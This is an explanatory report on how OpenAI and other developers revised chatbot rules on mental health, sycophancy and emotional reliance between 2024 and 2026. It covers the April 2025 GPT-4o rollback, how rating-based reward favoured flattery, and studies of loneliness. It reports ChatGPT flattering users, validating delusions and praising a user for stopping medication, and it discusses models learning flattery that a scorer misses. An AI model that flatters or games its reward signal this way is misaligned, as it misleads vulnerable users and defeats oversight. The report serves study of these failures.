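# How AI developers revised chatbot policies on mental health and emotional reliance, 2024–2026

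## How chatbot behaviour is set, and the mental-health rules in force before April 2025

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose assistants, built to answer questions, draft text, write code and tutor students. Their makers train a language model on large amounts of text, then adjust it for conversation so that it can reply to what a person types or says. Some people also began to confide in these assistants about grief, loneliness, suicidal thoughts or beliefs that nobody around them shared. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offered continuing conversation with an artificial character from the start. Between 2024 and 2026, the makers of both kinds of product rewrote their rules for users who are in distress, deluded or emotionally attached.

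The rules AI developers started from suited uses other than emotional support. OpenAI announced the first draft of its rules in May 2024. The worked examples in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) cover shoplifting, an algebra lesson, dizziness on standing up, a Valentine's card and a user who thinks the Earth is flat, but none shows a user in distress.

### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when doing so goes against the facts or the user's own interest. A model is sycophantic if it praises a bad essay because the writer seems proud of it, but not if the essay deserves the praise. It can also sympathise with a user who feels watched without being sycophantic, as long as it does not confirm that anyone is watching.

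Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This harm distinguishes it from ordinary use for support. Someone who talks through a bad day with a chatbot, feels better and then goes to dinner with a friend is using it for support, even if this happens every week, but they have begun to rely on it if they stop seeing the friend because the chatbot is easier company. Hours of use and affection for the chatbot are therefore, on their own, weak evidence of emotional reliance.

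A reader who knows the facts can often spot sycophancy in a single exchange. Reliance is harder to spot because it concerns a person's life, and the transcript may show only friendly conversation. This matters because most chatbot rules describe what a good reply looks like.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can revise a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt, changing safeguards in the surrounding product, retraining the model, or updating the published document that states how the model should behave. These methods are listed roughly from fastest to slowest.

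The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Because it is only text, a developer can change and deploy it without retraining the model. For example, a developer can add an instruction to stop complimenting users, though this may only partly suppress the habit if training has strengthened it. Changing the prompt also cannot give the model a skill it lacks.

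Product safeguards, such as parental controls, break reminders and alerts to a contact, sit outside the model. They take engineering work but no model training, and they can use information that the model does not have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely knows the user's full situation. It may not even have the whole conversation, because ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to their newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. A timer or an age check does not have this limitation. But these safeguards do not change the model's replies, so a user who dismisses a break reminder goes back to the same model.

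Retraining changes the model's tendencies, including in situations that no written instruction covers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate the model's responses, and the developer turns the ratings into a reward signal, a score used to make higher-rated responses more likely. The developer must then test the new model before release. The results of retraining are also less certain than those of editing a text. OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts its rules and can never cover every context. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

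The behaviour document is the slowest of the four to change, at least at OpenAI, where any employee can propose an edit but a broad group from across the company has to approve the final text. Editing it changes the target that trainers aim at, that testers measure against and that outsiders can hold the company to, but it doesn't change models already in service. Because OpenAI tries to write the document slightly ahead of practice, a rule can appear before any model follows it.

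A change at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others. A company may publish a rule that its model does not follow, or have an internal policy that it has not published.

### The Model Spec

OpenAI calls its behaviour document the Model Spec, and Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. OpenAI planned to give the first draft of the *Model Spec* (2024) to researchers and data labellers as guidelines for producing RLHF data. The company had not yet used the draft in that form, although parts of it came from documents already used for RLHF.

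By March 2026, OpenAI described humans, rather than the model, as the Spec's main audience. It wanted employees, users, outside developers and policymakers to use the text to debate what the model should do and to tell whether a given behaviour was deliberate or a mistake. The company called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The document sets out intended behaviour but omits the training method, the product features around the model and many internal policy distinctions.

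The central part of OpenAI's Model Spec is what the company calls the chain of command. Every rule in the document, and every instruction the model receives in a conversation, has a level of authority, and when two conflict the model should follow the one with the higher level. The version of 12 February 2025 has four levels for its rules: platform, developer, user and guideline. Later versions use the labels "root" and "system" for the rules at the top. "Developer" here means a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, such as a tutoring service or a companion app.

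| Level in early 2025 | Who can override a rule at this level | Rules that bear on distressed or attached users |
|---|---|---|
| Platform (later root and system) | Neither application developers nor users | Do not encourage self-harm |
| Developer | Application developers, by explicit instruction | Provide information without giving regulated advice (legal, medical, financial) |
| User | Application developers and users, by explicit instruction | Support users in mental health discussions; Don't be sycophantic; Be empathetic |
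| Guideline | Application developers and users, explicitly or through context | Be engaging; Highlight possible misalignments |

A user can override the rule against abuse, for instance, by asking the model to be abusive. In one of the Spec's examples, a short, balding professor asks the model to mock him, and the correct response is to do so. But a user who asks for help building a bomb cannot override the rule against dangerous instructions, because it is a platform-level rule.

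OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which introduced the February version, stressed customizability and intellectual freedom and noted that users and developers could override most of the Model Spec. As evidence for the revision, the post cited public feedback, OpenAI's own alignment research, experience from deployment, and pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but it did not mention clinicians.

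Because the rule against sycophancy was set at user level, the maker of a companion app could instruct a character to flatter its users, and a model that complied would not have broken the rule. The maker could also switch off all the guidance on mental-health conversations except the prohibition on encouraging self-harm.

### Self-harm and mental health

OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of the first draft of its Model Spec lists six rules and ten default behaviours. None of their titles mentions self-harm, mental health or sycophancy, though the full text might. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024) proposed splitting the rule on information hazards in two, one for catastrophic risks and one for information that enables or encourages self-harm. This suggests that the draft dealt with self-harm under the broader rule on information hazards.

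By February 2025, self-harm had its own platform-level rule. The model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should convey that the user is not alone and that people can help, and it should always advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent. In the accompanying example, a user asks for harmful information, and the model declines, responds with sympathy, gives a crisis line number and offers to keep listening.

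The guidance on mental-health discussions sits two levels lower, at user level, and covers how the model should respond. The model should first acknowledge what the user feels, without judgement. Where appropriate, it should encourage the user to seek further support, and it can offer crisis resources, ideally local ones. OpenAI says the model should avoid giving unrealistic reassurance, normalising harmful behaviour, diagnosing, recommending particular treatments or medication, and pretending to know what the user is going through. The model should also never change the subject or quit the conversation.

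OpenAI illustrates this with a user who mentions suicidal thoughts, and marks three replies as violations. In the first, the model says it is not a therapist and immediately refers the user to a hotline. In the second, it urges the user to stay positive, and in the third, it says it is uncomfortable and suggests another topic. Judging by these examples, OpenAI worried that the model would be cold, falsely cheerful or evasive with someone in crisis. The guidance addresses this sensible concern in some detail.

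The guidance is much less useful for conversations that go on for weeks. Each of its examples consists of one message and one reply, partly because OpenAI keeps the Spec's examples short to mark the boundary between good and bad replies and does not try to simulate realistic conversations. In early 2025, the guidance contained nothing on how a reply should change when the same user came back every night with the same despair.

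### The rule against sycophancy

The February version also contains a rule titled "Don't be sycophantic". For objective questions, the facts in a reply should not change with the user's phrasing. The model may sympathise with the reasons for a user's view but should not change its own position merely to agree. For subjective questions, such as a request for criticism, it should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board".

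OpenAI's examples involve low stakes. One user dislikes a definition of the electoral college, another has written a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a third asks which president the model prefers. In each case, flattery would make the answer slightly worse. OpenAI wrote no example in which a user's health or grip on reality depended on the model disagreeing with them.

The section on honesty has a closer example, in which a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. OpenAI marks the reply that she surely will if he is sorry as a violation, because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety. In February the company still allowed white lies that were necessary for being a good conversational partner, but its Model Spec of 11 April 2025 barred them. OpenAI therefore already had a written rule against flattery, and had just tightened it, when it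 released the GPT-4o update in late April 2025.

### Reliance, delusion and mania

Neither the February version nor the April version's passages on mental health, sycophancy and empathy mention emotional reliance, delusion or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood, often with little sleep and inflated confidence). When OpenAI cautioned users in February against relying on the model, its concern was accuracy. It said they should not depend solely on the model's answers in legal, medical or financial matters.

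Several of OpenAI's rules tend to encourage attachment. Under "Be engaging", OpenAI asks the model to recognise when a user wants a conversation partner, even if the user has not said so, and to try to meet that need. It also asks the model to avoid winding down a conversation before the user signs off. When a user calls the assistant their favourite AI, the assistant in the approved reply thanks them and says it looks forward to many more conversations. OpenAI marks a reply that deflects the compliment as a violation.

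Some of OpenAI's rules could discourage emotional reliance. The model should not pretend to be human or to have feelings, and it should not confidently claim to be conscious. By default it should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. In one example, a user grieving for a parent believes their friends are tired of hearing about it, and the approved reply suggests a support group or a therapist before offering to listen. The guideline "Highlight possible misalignments" could also apply, since it asks the model to point out, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. But the goals OpenAI assumes by default are learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking, with no mention of friendships or sleep. The model should also defer to the user's decision once they have understood the concern, so it could have followed all of these rules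 with someone who was steadily withdrawing from everyone else.

OpenAI's closest guidance on delusion was an example in which a user insists that the Earth is flat. In May 2024, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model was not there to persuade the user. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it raised the question of how far a model is responsible for not reinforcing misinformation. By February 2025, the approved reply repeated the scientific consensus that the Earth is not flat, then declined to argue.

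That approach is reasonable for users who hold an eccentric opinion but can weigh the evidence and make up their own minds. OpenAI gave the model no separate instruction for users whose illness has impaired that ability.

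## User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, thirteen days after tightening the honesty rules in its Model Spec. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI traced part of the cause to users' ratings of the replies they received, a source of evidence it had good reason to value.

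### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately and posted screenshots. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised a user's clarity and self-trust when they pretended to have paranoid delusions. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention that ChatGPT saw potential in a "soggy cereal cafe" when a user asked as a joke whether it was a good business idea.

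Screenshots cannot show how common such replies were, and at least two of these three users were deliberately testing the model. But OpenAI did not dispute the pattern. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

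On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the quickest fix available. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published both versions of the prompt, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

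An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the problem. The company later corrected this, saying that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new wording was a temporary measure until the old model was back. Other observers told Willison that the phrase had been in the prompt long before the problem began, which also suggests that training was the cause.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier model first. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Altman's promise that paying users would get it later on 29 April.

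The rollback only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of the updates Altman had just called too sycophantic. They report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April version had not yet been released, so withdrawing it could not have removed whatever those people were responding to.

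### How training on ratings favoured flattery

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its 2 May account explains the training.

OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people and by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each response on several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

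For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes it had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

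A simplified example shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not released the real ones. Suppose there are only two signals, and a user has asked for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user ratings. If ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

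- Candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer wins once 0.5 + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which happens when *w* exceeds 0.375.

| Weight on user ratings (*w*) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candour |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candour |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Neither |
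| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattery |

Flattery can score higher than candour even when user ratings carry less than half of the total weight, as they do at *w* = 0.4. Testing each change separately can also miss the problem. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, candour still scores higher after either change alone, but flattery scores higher after both. Because training repeats the comparison over many prompts, even a small difference in score can push the model steadily in one direction.

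OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not specify what the primary signal measured. Its short post described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while its long post described them as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both could be true if ratings had previously entered training by another route, but outsiders cannot tell how large the change was. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. In both accounts, user approval contributed to the failure, but they differ on whether it was the main cause or one of several.

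Ratings are still useful evidence. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and users can judge as well as any outside expert whether an answer was readable or addressed their question. But a rating records only the user's preference at the moment of reading. A person whom ChatGPT congratulates for stopping their medication may like the reply. If they become ill six weeks later, they are unlikely to change the rating, and the reply will already have counted as a success in training. Collecting more ratings does not solve this problem, because each one still records a momentary preference and not how the person fared later.

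Users in the pre-release test liked the model, but other users ridiculed it within hours of its release. One plausible reason is that a person who reads praise of their own idea can't compare it with the praise other people receive. Once people posted their conversations, they could see that the model praised everyone extravagantly.

### Why OpenAI's checks did not stop the release

OpenAI checked each candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations tested maths, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed sets of prompts. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, but they also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Internal experts talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small group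 of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of everyone else.

The offline evaluations looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test also looked good, but it had a more basic problem. OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter, and a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of finalists because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

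The expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some of them felt the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees also described a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it admitted in May. In either account, the company chose favorable metrics over its testers' unease, a decision it has since called wrong.

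Simon Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of people who had talked to the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

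That criticism is hard to answer because OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec already included a rule against flattery. A stricter rule would have changed little, because training rewarded the behaviour that the rule discouraged and testing did not check whether the model followed it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

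In its two posts, OpenAI undertook to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before its release;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add tests for sycophancy, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
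- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give long-term satisfaction a heavy weight when it uses feedback, and let users choose among several default personalities.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through after withdrawing the update comes from its sycophancy tests. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the company's next major model in August 2025, describes how OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In random samples of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

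The fixed test shows a fall of about 64% for the main model, which roughly agrees with the figures from live use. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, and the A/B test by then measured what the model did as well as whether people liked it. But OpenAI designed the measure, trained the model on a sycophancy score and reported the results itself, and it called the live-use figures preliminary.

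Training against a sycophancy score risks rewarding flattery that the scorer does not recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, argues that a model trained this way could learn to flatter people without their noticing, though it accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement on GPT-4o's in the short term. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had made a similar point in April. He thought people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it, VentureBeat reported.

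In a Reddit question-and-answer session just after the rollback, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, said the company was building more detailed measures to distinguish genuine support from uncritical agreement. These would help with flattery that a careful reader can identify, but would not resolve the concern about flattery that careful readers miss. The GPT-5 figures do not resolve it either, because they count only what the scorer caught.

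Later OpenAI reports are less informative about sycophancy. The tables of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, list no section on it. Neither does the table of contents in *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI may still run the test internally. But when Digital Trends summarised the company's progress in October 2026, its figure for sycophancy was still the reduction of more than two-thirds that OpenAI had claimed for GPT-5, which was by then over a year old.

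OpenAI did broaden its testing in other ways. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a set of test conversations on emotional reliance that OpenAI created with an October 2025 update. By April 2026 it was also running long conversations in which simulated users push the model towards bad replies on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. These tests count every reply, so they can detect a model that replies well at first but badly later.

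Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested it on past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. It replaced the last reply in each conversation with one from the new model and had software label the results. The test predicted that the share of replies breaking OpenAI's mental-health rules would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Because this method judges replies against a policy, it avoids the weakness of the 2025 A/B test, which rewarded replies for being popular. However, it replaces only one reply in a conversation shaped by an older model, so it cannot show the effects of talking to the new model for weeks.

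There is less evidence on alpha testing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. That resembles the promised phase, but it used selected partners rather than ordinary ChatGPT users who volunteer, and the partners may not include many people who discuss their personal troubles with ChatGPT.

OpenAI did better at announcing updates. The August 2026 report, for example, accompanied a change to existing products and disclosed a result that the company could have left out. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with policy fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop that OpenAI reported as statistically significant.

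OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that tests with live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The decision closely resembled the one in April 2025, when OpenAI gave good results from live users more weight than a warning from another source. OpenAI had since committed to blocking launches on such warnings even when A/B tests looked good.

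However, the live tests in 2026 checked for harmful replies, whereas those in 2025 had largely measured approval and usage. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and the new model still scored higher on self-harm than GPT-5.3 Instant and the first two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. But harmful replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so a live test can easily miss a change in their frequency. The decision shows that a significant decline on a mental-health test did not automatically stop a launch.

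OpenAI has since adopted a formal check that can block a model's use, but for another kind of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because Astra has advanced hacking abilities and can act on its own. The evaluations are evidence that OpenAI can make a behavioural test binding, but not that it has done so for flattery.

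By the end of November 2025, users could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". It is harder to find evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction. The method OpenAI described for GPT-5 usefully penalises sycophantic replies, but it does not measure whether people are better off after months of use.

The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the company's attention to return visits by saying that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. Many surely do, but a count of daily users does not distinguish them from people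 who come back because they depend on it.

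## Experiments and usage studies on emotional reliance

To detect emotional reliance, researchers have to ask users about their lives outside the conversation, preferably more than once. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already done this in a month-long trial of ChatGPT, alongside a large analysis of everyday use, before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The paper on the trial is dated 25 March 2025, but OpenAI did not yet consider this kind of research in its release decisions.

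### The OpenAI–MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the form and topic of conversations with ChatGPT affect how lonely or dependent people become. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and received $100 for completing the study.

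The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned each person a type of conversation. Some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, some got a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

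Questionnaires covered loneliness, time and contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means compulsive use with harmful consequences. A person can score high on dependence without having given anything up, so the score only approximates emotional reliance.

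| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

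The numbers are regression coefficients, and a dash means that the researchers reported no statistically significant difference. The researchers randomly assigned voices and topics to participants, so those comparisons can show cause and effect. The column on longer use shows a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

With daily time held constant, voice users had slightly lower levels of loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users. But the voices themselves affected how long people used the chatbot. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 minutes for people using text. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, the comparison leaves out that harm. A developer deciding whether to offer the voice would want to know its total effect, including the effect of longer conversations.

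The trial gives little support for making chatbots more reserved. Among people who talked for longer, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. The researchers' software also classified 12.6% of the neutral voice's messages as failing to offer support, compared with 8.3% of the engaging voice's.

People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but less dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own topics. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have come to rely on ChatGPT for decisions and problem-solving. Software that checks for reliance only in conversations about feelings would not detect this.

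Across all nine groups, participants finished slightly less lonely than they began, and they also socialised slightly less. Neither change is much evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every participant used it. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both. Dropout is a further problem, since 61% of recruits did not finish. If people who found their daily chats upsetting tended to leave, the results from those who stayed would make the chatbot look better than it was.

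### Heavy use and loneliness

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

OpenAI had better data on those people. In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as affection, pet names and requests for support. No human read the conversations. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

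Power users showed more emotional signs than other users on every classifier, but most showed very few. Among roughly 6,000 power users who wrote mainly in English, emotional signs were concentrated in the top tenth, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the researchers' mid-November 2024 survey, which received 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

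An average over all users would therefore hide most of what matters about reliance. Phang and colleagues drew this conclusion and urged other researchers to study the heaviest users. But causation is hard to establish in such studies. Suppose, for example, that a researcher measures loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and finds that heavy chatbot users average 3.0 and light users 2.0.

| What is really happening | Heavy users, a year ago and now | Light users, a year ago and now | Gap now | Loneliness the chatbot caused |
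|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people use chatbots more | 3.0, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Chatbots make people lonelier | 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Break-ups lead to loneliness and to heavy use | 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A single survey finds the same gap in all four cases. Surveying the same people twice lets a researcher rule out some of the cases, because loneliness that was there from the start can't be the result of later use. But the researcher still can't tell whether the chatbot or a break-up caused the harm. That requires randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not, so that break-ups are about equally common in both groups, and then comparing how lonely the groups become.

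In OpenAI's data on ordinary use, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, there was no clear sign that voice led to more emotional conversation. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who wanted emotional conversation had been choosing voice.

The trial data are consistent with loneliness and time spent using ChatGPT each influencing the other. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, although the correlation was very weak (−0.09). Those who used it more socialised less by the end (−0.22), but time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. Some of that association could reflect events that the questionnaires did not cover.

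*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being among users of the companion app Character.AI, through less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 took a second about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the dropouts and got consistent results when they looked only at people who still used chatbots. Following people for a year is far more informative than following them for four weeks. But participants chose how much to use the app, so this study also cannot rule out that something else, such as a break-up, both increased their use and lowered their well-being.

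Other studies have found the opposite correlation. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used conversational AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human contacts. Among users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the lonely. The Guangzhou study was a single survey and can't establish cause, but it suggests that a developer who treats all companionship as reliance will misclassify many people.

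### Companion chatbots and loneliness in controlled trials

The best-known evidence that companion chatbots help comes from an earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which reports six studies. Two searched real chats and app reviews for mentions of loneliness. Two more measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, one in a single session and the other over a longer period. Another compared a companion built for the study with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple task chatbot, to test whether feeling heard explained the benefit. The last study measured loneliness only after the conversation and found the effect again, which makes it less likely that people reported an improvement because they had been asked twice.

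The experiments are reasonable evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness, but users could still come to rely on them. A person who feels less lonely after an evening with a chatbot has a good reason to spend the next evening the same way. Whether this is harmful depends on what they would have done instead, which the experiments did not address.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted to connect socially tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on how they interacted with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

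This result counts against the assumption that companion apps are addictive by nature. But with about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it would almost certainly miss a large effect confined to one person in fifty. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, dependency-like use and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some subgroups, but there is no estimate yet of how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

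### Warmth, attachment and goodbyes

A developer has far more control over how its chatbot behaves than over whether its users are lonely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), which appeared in December 2025, was the most direct test of that behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in building a relationship.

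The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had not faded. Averaged over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and 10 points higher on feeling understood. Sadness when conversations ended rose during the study, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

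This is stronger evidence than any correlation with time spent, because the researchers controlled the cause. It also adds to the case against training on users' ratings, because how people rate a warm model after a first conversation overstates how much they will like it a month later.

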